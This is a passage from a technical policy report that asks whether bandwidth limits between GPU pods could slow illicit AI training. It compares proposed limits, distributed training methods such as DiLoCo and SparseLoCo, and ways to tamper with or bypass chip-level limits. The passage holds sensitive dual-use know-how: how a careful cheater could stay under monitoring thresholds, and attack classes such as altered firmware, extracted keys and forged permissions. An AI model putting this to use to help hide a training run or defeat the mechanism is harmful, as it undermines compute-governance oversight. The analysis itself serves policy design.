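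- training: 405 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds per step ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction
- inference: 40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits per token ≈ 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s)

The inference figure is for reading prompts, which is faster than writing answers. Meta reported about 5,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs, and Scher and Thiergart scaled this up to 128 GPUs. Seventeen bits are enough to give every token in the model's vocabulary its own number.

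By this estimate, training needs 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference, but Scher and Thiergart set their limit only slightly above what inference needs. They assumed that low-communication training could send 100 times less data in each exchange and make exchanges 100 times less often, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. They then divided this by about 100, because they wanted even this kind of training to take 100 times longer than normal, and arrived at a limit of 1 megabit per second, or 0.125 MB/s, in each direction.

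That is only 1.5 times what inference needs. If training methods improved by another factor of ten, no limit could slow training 100-fold without also slowing inference. Scher and Thiergart call their numbers illustrative and say the allowance for better training methods is a large source of error.

### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin looked for the gap on real hardware. Scher supervised their project, so their work is not an independent check of his calculation. They used two nodes on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, each with two A100 GPUs. The GPUs inside a node communicated over PCIe at about 32 GB/s in each direction, and a 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) Ethernet link joined the nodes. A small program on each node recorded the traffic.

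The first training job fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on web text for 400 steps, and the second was a similar job with a small mixture-of-experts model. Both used fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU stores only part of the model. This creates more traffic than synchronising gradients alone, because the GPUs must also collect the missing parameters from one another in every step.

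For inference, they ran three models that produced text, images and video.

| Work | Model | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Training | Mixtral 3.7B (mixture of experts) | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Text answers of up to 1,024 tokens | Llama 2 70B | about 10 KB/s on average |
| Images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | Stable Diffusion XL | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
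| Five-second video clips | Wan2.2 | below 1 MB/s, in widely spaced bursts |

Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 MB/s between nodes. All three kinds of inference stayed below it once the model had loaded, while ordinary training exceeded it by a factor of 2,000 to 3,000. A low-communication training run also set off their alarm. They tested only the alarm and never slowed the link to 1 MB/s, so their claim that a hard limit would stop training from finishing in a reasonable time is a prediction. That prediction is safe for the two ordinary jobs, because sending the same data at 1 MB/s would take thousands of times longer.

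The test provides much weaker evidence that 1 MB/s is enough for inference. The text model received one request every two seconds and answered each in about 500 words, or roughly 350 tokens per second. A busy 72-GPU rack can generate hundreds of times as many. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB/s for such a rack, which is above the limit they propose. The image model reached 70% of the limit at the same request rate, so a node that worked twice as fast would probably exceed it.

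Scher and Thiergart had worried that a limit might rule out image and video work altogether. The test eases this concern for small services but not for large ones. They suggested, among other things, reserving certain pods for this work and watching them more closely.

The models were also small enough to fit on one or two GPUs, whereas commercial services often spread a model over dozens. The monitoring program also did not cover management networks. The graphs mostly show five-minute averages, which hide short bursts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose the threshold partly by eye from these graphs and say that this won't give the most accurate value. Their experiment is good evidence of a large gap between ordinary training and light inference, but it does not establish where in that gap a commercial data centre's limit should be.

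### Starting from what inference needs

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It estimates the most data that a fully loaded pod could need and sets the limit above that. The document is a company's design brief for a system that nobody has yet built or attacked. Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, generated the appendix that contains the calculation, but the arithmetic is simple enough to check.

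The pod is a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. It serves a model with 6 trillion parameters, Lucid's estimate for a leading current model, of which 400 billion are active for each token. When the rack reads prompts, the speed of its processors determines the rate. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter:

- 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second ÷ (2 × 400 × 10⁹) = 450,000 tokens per second
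- 450,000 tokens per second × 4 bytes = 1.8 MB/s

Lucid Computing triples this to allow for encryption, web formatting and repeated requests, which gives 5 to 6 MB/s. Images need more data per input token, perhaps 50 to 150 bytes, so a pod receiving mostly images might take in 30 to 60 MB/s.

The rack's memory speed determines how fast it can generate answers. The GPUs must read all 6 TB of parameters to produce one more token for each user, and they can do this about 90 times per second. With just over 1,000 users at once, the rack generates about 100,000 tokens per second, or 1 to 2 MB/s including overhead. A service that returned embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meaning of a text, might send 10 MB/s.

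Lucid roughly doubles the largest of these figures and recommends a limit of 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. The outgoing limit could be much lower. A limit of 20 MB/s would still be twice Lucid's worst case for outgoing data, and gradients would take about six times as long to leave the pod. A pod that handled only text would need about 12 MB/s in and 4 MB/s out with the same margin.

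Lucid's cap would not slow the training run that Scher and Thiergart wanted to prevent. That run needs 13.1 MB/s, about a tenth of the cap. A newer pod that trained five times as fast would need about 65 MB/s, still below the cap. Lucid accepts this because it wants to stop only the training of models larger than today's biggest, which would not fit in one pod during training. Its design also has a router that sends requests to pods at random. Lucid estimates that the cap and router together would slow training of a model ten times larger at least 350-fold.

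### The proposals in one unit

The next table also includes two per-rack values from an online essay, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* One is for replacing the fast cables between racks with slow ones, and the other is for devices that check the data rate on a cable. The last column uses DeepSeek-V3's 1.34 TB gradient.

| Proposal | Chips that share the limit | Limit (MB/s) | Limit per chip (MB/s) | Time to send one gradient |
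|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1 GB/s figure, if it applies to each chip of a 72-chip pod | 72 | 72,000 | 1,000 | 19 seconds |
| Early 1 GB/s figure, if it applies to the bureau's whole product | 256 | 1,000 | 3.9 | 22 minutes |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 125 | 1.7 | 3 hours |
| Slow cables between racks | one rack | 100 | depends on the rack | 3.7 hours |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 16 days |
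| Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 0.125 | 0.001 | 4 months |
| Devices that check the data rate | one rack | 0.1 | depends on the rack | 5 months |

If the early figure applies to each chip, a 72-chip pod could send up to 72 GB/s, which is 576 times Lucid's cap. The number of chips matters in the later proposals too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 1 MB/s limit covered a node of two GPUs. At the same rate per chip, a rack of 72 would get 36 MB/s, so a regulator who limited the whole rack to 1 MB/s would be allowing each chip 36 times less than in their test.

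### Permitted work that needs more

A low limit could obstruct several kinds of work unrelated to training a new model. The table shows how long some common transfers would take. Cached context is the key-value cache from the first section. The cache sizes come from *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) and, for the long request, from *Lynx* (2026).

| Transfer | Size | At 125 MB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 0.125 MB/s |
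|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached context for 4,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 GB | 2 seconds | 4.5 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Cached context for 4,000 tokens, Llama 3 70B | 1.3 GB | 10 seconds | 22 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| Cached context for one long request | 23.5 GB | 3 minutes | 6.5 hours | 2.2 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B, complete model | 810 GB | 1.8 hours | 9.4 days | 75 days |

**Loading models.** Scher and Thiergart would let a pod use its fast connection occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, loading Llama would take about 16 seconds. But if the connection were fast in both directions, pods could use it to synchronise a training run. At 6.2 seconds per step, they would have to train for about 28,000 steps between exchanges, compared with 500 in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's low-communication test. Allowing fast transfers only into the pod would prevent this.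 Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the model to a server that the inspectors trust, where they could check it before it enters the pod.

**Serving one model across several pods.** If each token required sending 16 kilobytes between pods, as in the first section's example, Lucid's cap would allow about 7,800 tokens per second, while the rack in Lucid's calculation can read 450,000. A cap of 0.125 MB/s would allow about eight tokens per second, too slow for more than a handful of users. Operators therefore have to fit a model inside one pod to serve it at a reasonable speed, and the pods have to grow if the models do.

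**Moving cached context.** Many large services now split inference between two groups of machines. One group reads the prompt, which mainly takes processing power, and the other writes the answer, which mainly takes fast memory. The first group must send its cached context to the second before the second can start writing. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, calls this split the standard architecture for large-scale serving.

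The researchers measured how quickly a group of eight H200 GPUs produces cached context from prompts of 32,000 tokens. The rate ranged from 2.6 to 60 gigabits per second, depending on the model. Nine such groups have 72 GPUs, so if they sent all their caches to other pods, they would need:

- 9 × 2.6 ≈ 23 gigabits per second for the model with the least traffic
- 9 × 60 = 540 gigabits per second for the model with the most

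Lucid's cap is 1 gigabit per second. Operators of current data centres have little reason to reduce this traffic, since *Beyond the Buzz* (2025) calculated that their existing networks can carry it without becoming a bottleneck.

Newer models produce much less cache data. Many use ordinary attention in only a fraction of their layers, and the other layers store a summary that does not grow with the length of the text. In the Moonshot measurements, one such model produced data at a thirteenth of the rate of a conventional one. But smaller caches are also more practical to send over longer distances. The same paper models a service in which 32 H200s process long prompts and send the resulting caches to another cluster at an average of 13 gigabits per second. At Lucid's rate per chip, those 32 GPUs together would get less than half a gigabit per second.

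An operator could avoid the problem by reading prompts and writing answers in the same pod, which a 72-GPU rack has enough memory to do. The cost may be modest, since the paper estimates that sending long prompts to a separate cluster raises throughput by about 15% for the same money. Pods of eight GPUs would have less room for both jobs, and an operator who keeps old caches in shared storage would lose the saving from doing so at any pod size. An exemption for cached context would be risky, because a device that only counts bytes cannot distinguish a cache from a gradient. At 13 gigabits per second, a full gradient of DeepSeek-V3 would take 14 minutes to send.

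The limit doesn't affect fine-tuning inside one pod, but fine-tuning across several pods has the same traffic pattern as the training that the limit is meant to stop. Both of the "violating" runs in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test were fine-tuning jobs on small models, of a kind that many companies might run legitimately.

Lucid's design is stricter, because each pod may only answer inference requests. Developers could not fine-tune models there, install software as needed or debug a program interactively. For a web search, the pod would send a description of the search to an outside computer, which would run it and return the result as a new request. The random router might send that request to a different pod, so the outside computer would have to resend the whole conversation. A conversation of 100,000 tokens is only about 400 kilobytes of text, but the new pod would have to process all of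 it from the start.

**Scientific computing.** Weather models and similar simulations divide space into blocks, and each block needs the values at its neighbours' edges before it can compute the next moment. As an illustration, take a pod that simulates a cube of 1,000 cells on each side, with ten four-byte numbers in each cell. It would have to send the outer layer of all six faces:

- 6 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells × 40 bytes = 240 MB per step

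This would take two seconds at Lucid's cap and four minutes at 1 MB/s, and a simulation may need many thousands of steps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test such simulations. They also left out the experiments that AI developers run before a final training run, which account for a significant share of chip use. A regulator could exempt a supercomputing centre from the limit, but would then need another way to check that nobody was training AI models there.

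### Why a number in silicon is harder to choose

The right value depends on the models that people serve and the methods they use to train, and both change faster than chips wear out. Scher and Thiergart did their calculation for Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3, which appeared a month after their report, uses only 37 billion. The same 128 H100s could therefore read up to 11 times as many tokens per second, and would need up to 0.93 MB/s, about seven times the proposed limit of 0.125 MB/s. If a manufacturer had built that limit into the chips, their owners could not have run DeepSeek-V3 at full speed.

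Progress in training, by contrast, lowers the safe limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that fixed sets may rapidly lose their effect as distributed training becomes more efficient. A designer who fixes the limit in silicon has to predict both trends for the whole life of the chip. If the limit is too low, nobody can unlock the extra capacity the owner paid for, and if it is too high, the authority cannot reduce it.

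*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* similarly objects that fixed limits on a chip's processing power also restrict permitted work. A limit set in software or network equipment can be adjusted as the evidence changes. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the authority can attach a bandwidth limit when it approves a cluster, so a pod that makes videos could have a higher limit than one that writes text. But a government can remove such a limit as easily as it can adjust it. Scher and Thiergart say that restrictions meant to last for decades would need something more permanent than network equipment.

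A chip could combine a permanent ceiling in its circuits with a lower working limit that the authority adjusts through signed permissions. If the ceiling matched Lucid's cap of 125 MB/s, the authority could hold text-only pods to 12 MB/s, and anyone who stole its signing key could raise that limit only to 125 MB/s. The manufacturer would still have to choose the ceiling in advance. A ceiling of 125 MB/s would permanently rule out moving all cached context between pods, because even the model with the least traffic in Moonshot's 32,000-token test would need about 23 times that rate.

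## Can training be reorganised to fit under the limit?

Developers already have methods that let groups of chips train one model while exchanging hundreds of times less data than usual. With these methods, training a model that fits inside one pod would take only about three times as long under a limit of 125 MB/s per pod. A limit of 1 MB/s would still make the same training several hundred times slower. Models too large for one pod are harder to train under a limit, while reinforcement learning and training small sets of added weights are easier. Most of these figures are calculations, because the published runs used links more than ten times as fast as 1 MB/s.

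### Synchronising less often

In ordinary data parallelism, all copies of a model average their gradients at every step. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, let the copies drift apart for a while instead. One round goes as follows:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same parameters and saves a copy of them.
2. Each group trains alone for a fixed number of steps, such as 500, on its own share of the text.
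3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the saved ones. The difference, called the outer gradient, contains everything the group has learned in this round.
4. The groups average their outer gradients.
5. Each group uses the average to correct the saved parameters, carrying over part of the corrections from earlier rounds, and starts the next round from the result.

The outer gradient has one number per parameter, like an ordinary gradient, so the whole saving comes from exchanging it less often. With eight groups, DiLoCo performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

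DiLoCo becomes less efficient as the number of groups grows. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a survey of the field, estimates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting computing by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. Each group also has to hold a complete copy of the model, so a pod's memory limits how large a model DiLoCo can train across pods.

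### Smaller updates, spread over time

DiLoCo exchanges all its data in one burst at the end of each round, while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronises them in turn. This makes the peaks in traffic much lower, though the total amount of data stays the same. The chips also keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later. Each number in the update is sent in four bits instead of 32. Experiments with two groups and models of up to 4 billion parameters found no loss of quality from the shorter numbers.

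They also simulated the link speed needed for chips to spend 95% of their time computing. For models of 1 to 100 billion parameters, the streaming method needed 1 to 5 gigabits per second (125 to 625 MB/s), compared with 100 to 300 gigabits per second for ordinary data parallelism. Lucid Computing recommends a limit of 125 MB/s for a pod, which is the low end of the streaming method's range.

Training during the exchange helps only for a short time, because the chips are using outdated parameters. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) gives five steps as the recommended maximum for the streaming method and finds that the gain is negligible on slow links. In its tests, overlapping training with the exchange without dividing the model into fragments caused training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to break down within 500 to 900 steps.

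Updates can shrink much further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a method called SparseLoCo, which sends only the 64 largest numbers out of every 4,096. Each takes two bits for its value and 12 for its position:

- 64 × (2 + 12) bits ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

The compressed update is 146 times smaller than an update in 32-bit numbers. Each group stores what it leaves out and adds it to later updates, so the information arrives late but is not lost. But every group downloads the separate updates of all the others, so incoming traffic grows with the number of groups.

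Google's latest version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), removes the need for the groups to keep pace with one another. Each group sends fragments to a central synchroniser, which merges whatever has arrived, even from a single group, and sends back the result. The goal was to keep training going when hardware fails. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional cluster that could drop its failed chips. A regulator therefore could not stop the run by disconnecting one suspicious pod.

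### Splitting the model between pods

SWARM, a method from 2023, is a form of pipeline parallelism for slow and unreliable links. Each group needs to hold only some of the model's layers, and several groups hold the same ones, so a sender can choose another partner if one is slow or fails. Lucid Computing cites a demonstration with a billion shared parameters over links slower than 200 megabits per second (25 MB/s).

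This traffic is harder to reduce than DiLoCo's. In DiLoCo, a group can wait 500 steps before averaging its parameters, but here a group can't process a piece of text until the previous group's activations arrive. The amount of data sent therefore depends on how much text the model processes.

Larger models, however, spend a smaller share of their time communicating, because doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the size of each token's activations but roughly quadruples the computing per token. The company Pluralis Research has also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a technique that, according to Epoch AI, makes activations up to 100 times smaller.

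### What developers have trained over slow links

The table lists some of the largest runs, with INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Connection | Way of saving traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | internet | DiLoCo, 100 steps, one-byte updates |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | internet | compressed updates at every step |
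| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test (2026) | 12 billion | not stated | 250 to 625 MB/s between four US regions | fragments sent without waiting |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | internet, 14 MB/s up and 63 MB/s down | SparseLoCo, 30 steps |

According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), Covenant-72B is the largest published training run based on DiLoCo. Up to 20 groups took part at a time, each with at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the model scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on almost twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. The two models also differ in their data and training recipes, so these scores can't isolate the effect of the slow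 links. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B took only about a seventh of the computing that Rahman gives for DeepSeek-V3.

The run's reported communication time is hard to reconcile with its stated link speeds. Lidin and colleagues report that the groups spent 20 minutes computing and 70 seconds communicating in each round. An update of 72 billion parameters at 0.22 bits each comes to about 2 GB, which would take 143 seconds to upload at the stated speed. Downloading 19 such updates would take about ten minutes. The actual links may have been faster than stated. The run shows that sparse updates can train a large model, but it is weaker evidence of how little bandwidth they need.

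Google's experiments allow a fairer comparison of quality because the researchers trained similar models with both methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports average benchmark scores of 64.1% for the new method and 64.4% for conventional training. In a simulation with eight data centres, conventional training needed 198 gigabits per second, while the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second (105 MB/s), which is below Lucid's limit of 125 MB/s.

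### Rahman's simulation

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, simulated a developer who hides a large training run in many small sites, none with more computing power than 16 H100s. The sites communicate over the internet for up to two years. The simulation discounts their total computing for several inefficiencies. Infrequent synchronisation wastes 2% to 10%, and compressing updates wastes about 1%. Averaging many copies of the model usually causes the largest loss, leaving between 15% and 90% of the computing effective.

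The next table shows the cheapest hardware that would reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, at different link speeds.

| Link speed per site | Sites | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 37.5 MB/s | 23 | $18.6 million |
| 12.5 MB/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 3.75 MB/s | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 1.25 MB/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

Cutting the speed from 125 to 12.5 MB/s raises the cost less than two and a half times, but cutting it again to 1.25 MB/s raises the cost 91 times. If the simulation is roughly right, a limit has to be as low as a few MB/s to seriously hinder sites of this size.

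The sites are much smaller than the pods in most proposals, though. By Lucid's figures, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs has about 23 times the peak speed of 16 H100s, so it finishes its steps sooner and has more to send in the same time. Under a limit of 125 MB/s, the rack has about as much bandwidth per unit of computing as one of Rahman's sites would have at 5.5 MB/s. But the rack also has far more memory, so it could train a larger model. The sites in the 125 MB/s row can only train a model of 91 billion parameters, which is too small to make good use of so much computing.

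The numbers at the slow end are the least certain. Rahman derived the losses from experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, while the slowest case uses more than 1,500 copies of a 310-billion-parameter model. That model would also be better than the one in the fastest case, so the rise in cost for equal quality is smaller than the rise shown in the table.

Rahman rejects bandwidth caps on internet connections as a countermeasure because a government can't slow down every household line to catch a few hidden sites. Rahman does write that a fixed set would directly block the communication that DiLoCo needs, but existing chips have no such limit. Partly in response to these results, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* adds a memory threshold to the institute's draft treaty. Any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory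 would have to register, even if its chips were slow. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of reaching 10²⁵ operations in secret by about half.

### Detecting a run and slowing it

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo on their two-node cluster, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Synchronising every 500 steps cut the traffic between the nodes from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link was idle most of the time, but each synchronisation produced a burst of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s. The monitor easily detected these bursts because they were at least 150 times its alarm threshold of 1 MB/s.

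Because the researchers never slowed the link, the test doesn't show how much a limit would slow the run, but their figures allow a rough estimate. At 2 GB/s, the 10 TB of the ordinary run would take about 83 minutes to send. If the DiLoCo run took equally long, then:

- average traffic: 100 GB ÷ 83 minutes ≈ 20 MB/s
- time to send 100 GB at 1 MB/s: about 28 hours, or 20 times as long as the run

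An enforced limit would thus have slowed this run about 20-fold, compared with the thousands for ordinary training.

A more careful cheater might avoid both the alarm and the slowdown. Sending fragments in turn would remove the bursts, but an average of 20 MB/s would still set off the alarm. SparseLoCo's compression would cut the average to between 0.14 and 0.27 MB/s, depending on whether the test used 32-bit or 16-bit updates. That is below both the 1 MB/s threshold and the hourly cap of 2 GB. It is still at least 14 times the traffic of the text model in the same experiments, so an inspector who knew what the pod was supposed to be doing might notice. But nobody has tried this combination with 500 steps between exchanges, and an 8-billion-parameter model is small enough to train inside one pod anyway.

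A capped chip in a country that admits no inspectors can't rely on an alarm, so the slowdown is all the protection it offers.

### A trillion parameters in every pod

A larger model gives a better idea of that slowdown. Suppose that each pod is a 72-GPU rack that trains its own copy of a model with one trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the copy takes up 16 of the rack's 20 TB of GPU memory. DiLoCo's saved parameters and past corrections need about another 8 TB, most of which the servers can keep in their ordinary memory. The pods synchronise after every 500 steps of ten seconds each and send one byte per parameter. If they pass the data around a ring, each pod sends, and also receives, nearly twice the size of the update:

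- exchange: 2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 125 × 10⁶ bytes per second = 16,000 seconds
- computation: 500 steps × 10 seconds = 5,000 seconds

If the pods compute while they communicate, each round takes 16,000 seconds instead of 5,000, a slowdown factor of 3.2. If they stop and wait, it takes 21,000 seconds, a factor of 4.2. Getting close to a factor of 3.2 would require about 100 fragments. Each fragment would travel for 160 seconds while the pod did five steps of training, which is the recommended maximum. At 1 MB/s, one exchange would take two million seconds, or 23 days, and the slowdown would be 400-fold.

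The next table covers updates of different sizes, on the assumption that computing and communication overlap completely. The last row is for SparseLoCo with 20 pods, so each pod receives 19 updates of 27 GB.

| Form of the updates | Slowdown at 125 MB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 0.125 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per parameter | 3.2 | 400 | 3,200 |
| Four bits per parameter | 1.6 | 200 | 1,600 |
| SparseLoCo, 20 pods | none | about 100 | about 830 |

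Steps of 20 seconds would halve all these factors. The calculation also assumes that the limit applies to each pod as a whole, that the pods use all of it, and that the model learns as much from each step as in ordinary training. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Covenant-72B synchronised every 30 steps, not every 500, and Epoch AI points out that developers haven't tested many of these savings at scale or in combination.

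An owner can make up for a slowdown by adding pods, so it is useful to ask how many pods it takes to outperform one pod training alone. At 125 MB/s with one-byte updates, four are enough. At 1 MB/s, the owner needs more than 400. A company with 100,000 accelerators has about 1,400 racks, and a 400-fold slowdown leaves it with the output of 3.5. Extending Epoch AI's trend, averaging 1,400 copies would waste another factor of about four:

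- at 1 MB/s: 1,400 ÷ 400 ÷ 4.1 ≈ 0.9 racks
- at 125 MB/s: 1,400 ÷ 3.2 ÷ 4.1 ≈ 107 racks

For this model, the stricter limit makes it pointless to pool the chips, while the looser one lets the company train about a hundred times faster than a single rack could. Four-bit updates would double both results without changing the conclusion.

### A model too large for any pod

Lucid Computing's estimates are for a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its guess for the size of a leading current model. At eight bytes per parameter, training would take 480 TB of memory. One copy of the model would fill the GPU memory of 36 racks, or 16 racks if the servers' ordinary memory were also used. DiLoCo helps little here because the racks that share a copy must constantly exchange activations.

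Lucid assumes that one rack without a limit could train on 12,000 tokens per second. In a chain of 36 racks, each rack sends about 32 kilobytes forward for every token and the same amount back:

- without a limit: 36 × 12,000 = 432,000 tokens per second
- at 125 MB/s: 125 × 10⁶ ÷ (2 × 32,768) ≈ 1,900 tokens per second

This is a slowdown by a factor of nearly 230. Lucid estimates about 220, because the racks at the two ends send data in only one direction. A chain of 16 racks has fewer crossings, which reduces the slowdown to about 90, and compressing the activations fourfold reduces it further, to about 25.

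Lucid's main estimate, a slowdown of at least 350-fold, includes the effect of its random router. Only about one pod in 16 would hold the layers that a given activation needs, so the cheater would have to send the data about 16 times on average. This raises the slowdown from 90-fold to about 1,500-fold, or 370-fold with compression.

A limit in the chip includes no such router, so the figures for the cap alone are the relevant ones. They change in inverse proportion to the limit:

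| Limit per pod | Slowdown without compression | With fourfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MB/s | 11 to 28 | about 3 |
| 125 MB/s | 90 to 220 | about 25 |
| 1 MB/s | 11,000 to 28,000 | about 3,000 |

Lucid means these as lower bounds and gives the cheater several advantages, such as perfect overlap and no breakdowns. It also warns that the evidence for compressing activations comes from fine-tuning models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. But Pluralis Research claims to have compressed them by up to 100 times in an 8-billion-parameter model it trained from scratch. If that worked at 60 trillion parameters, activations would hardly slow a 16-rack chain at 125 MB/s. The jump in size is so large that this is a reason to doubt the lower bound, but too weak a basis for a forecast. At 1 MB/s, training would still be more than 100 times slower, even with this technique.

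### Reinforcement learning and small added weights

Pretraining is the hardest kind of training to fit under a limit. Reinforcement learning is easier because most pods only generate attempts at a task and send them out as text. Any limit that allows pods to serve users also allows this. A smaller number of chips scores the attempts, updates the model and sends out the new parameters.

The pods can also tolerate delay. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep generating attempts with a version of the model that is often two to five steps old. INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralised run of this kind that Epoch AI found, collected attempts from more than 800 nodes to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much computing as those that trained the model.

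Suppose that one rack trains the one-trillion-parameter model and others generate attempts for it. The training rack sends each new version once to a storage server, which copies it to the other racks. At one byte per parameter, this takes:

- at 125 MB/s: 2.2 hours
- at 1 MB/s: 12 days

If each training step took an hour, the model generating attempts would be between 2.2 and 4.4 steps old at 125 MB/s, which is within the usual range. A limit of 1 MB/s would push it outside that range. Some designs allow a fast incoming link so that pods can load models. This would help the racks that generate attempts, but a slow outgoing link would still hold back the training rack, which has to send the full model.

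LoRA removes most of this obstacle, because the pods only need to exchange its small set of added weights. If the added weights were 0.1% of the model, an illustrative figure, there would be a billion of them, or 2 GB at two bytes each. Even at 1 MB/s, the training rack could send a new version in 33 minutes. Several racks could also train the added weights together. Passing 4 GB around a ring at 1 MB/s would take 4,000 seconds, less than the 5,000 seconds of computing in a DiLoCo round, so the limit would not slow training.

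In theory, then, an owner who already has a strong model could use many pods to improve it, even under a limit that made it pointless to pretrain a new one. How much the model would improve is a separate question. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also want researchers to investigate whether LoRA could replace ordinary pretraining methods.

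## Can the mechanism be tampered with or bypassed?

An owner with private access to the chips, a good laboratory and enough time could probably defeat a limit built with current technology. Nobody has tested this on a chip-level interconnect limit because nobody has built one, so the evidence comes from security reviews and experience with other hardware. An attacker may be able to get around a limit on communication between pods by compromising just one chip in each pod, whereas getting around a licence that every chip needs requires defeating every chip.

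### Where an attacker could start

The reviews describe a few broad classes of attack:

| Weakness | What the attacker gains | Cost in training speed | Main defences proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware | no limit on any chip with the same flaw | none | secure boot, small programs that experts can check formally |
| Extracted keys | outside chips can pose as members of a pod | none, if those chips are equally fast | memory that erases itself when someone disturbs it |
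| Forged permissions | a higher cap on every chip that trusts the stolen signing key | none | several signatories, separate keys for separate batches of chips |
| Physical modification | no limit on one chip | none, if the chip survives | enclosures, security circuits next to essential ones |
| A port without a limit | a way out of the pod with no tampering at all | sevenfold slower transfers for tensor parallelism, little or nothing for gradient synchronisation | a limit on every port |

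Firmware attacks are dangerous because once someone finds a flaw in the code that checks signatures, every owner of the same chip can use it. Ansari expects companies to look for such flaws before they try anything physical, and thinks that signed firmware and a properly enforced secure boot can in principle stop these attacks. An attacker who has the chip in hand can also try to make it skip a check by briefly disturbing its power supply or aiming a laser at it. Petrie considers such attacks unreliable even against a single circuit. Still, Ansari reviews flaws that have repeatedly been found in the protected areas of processors, and these suggest that a limit built on similar technology would need repairs throughout its life.

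A stolen private key lets one device impersonate another. O'Gara and colleagues describe this problem for location checks, where a chip in a permitted country could respond in place of one that has left the country. Petrie's security blocks avoid the risk because they store no secrets, only the public key needed to check a licence. Chips in a fixed set can't avoid storing secrets, because each needs a private key to prove its identity to the others.

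Forging a permission requires the authority's signing key or a weakness in the mathematics behind the signature. Petrie suggests requiring several signatures, and also using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft unlocks only one batch. An attacker might also destroy the keys. Under an adjustable cap, every chip would then permanently fall back to its low default, so the authority would need to keep backups of the keys in several places.

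As insurance against quantum computers, which may one day break common signature methods, Petrie would add some blocks that use no cryptography. Each would share 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and a valid licence would have to contain 50 of them, chosen at random by the block. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would have learned up to half of the secret and would have to guess the other 25 or so bits:

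- 2²⁵ ≈ 34 million guesses, or about a year at one guess per second

O'Gara and colleagues report falling prices for the electron microscopes that can image a chip and the ion beams that can alter it, but physical attacks are also getting harder because chips have smaller features and more layers than before. According to Petrie, the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse to edit the circuits of current AI chips.

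An attacker may be able to remove the restriction by moving the chip to a different circuit board, without modifying the chip itself. Reports in 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for data centres suggest that a restriction outside the chip won't last long once removing it is profitable. O'Gara and colleagues propose pairing components, so that each part checks the identity of the others and won't work in a new combination.

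### The detour through the host processor

An owner may be able to bypass the limit without tampering with it by sending data through a port it doesn't cover, such as the PCIe connection to the server's ordinary processor. O'Gara and colleagues expect this route to slow training.

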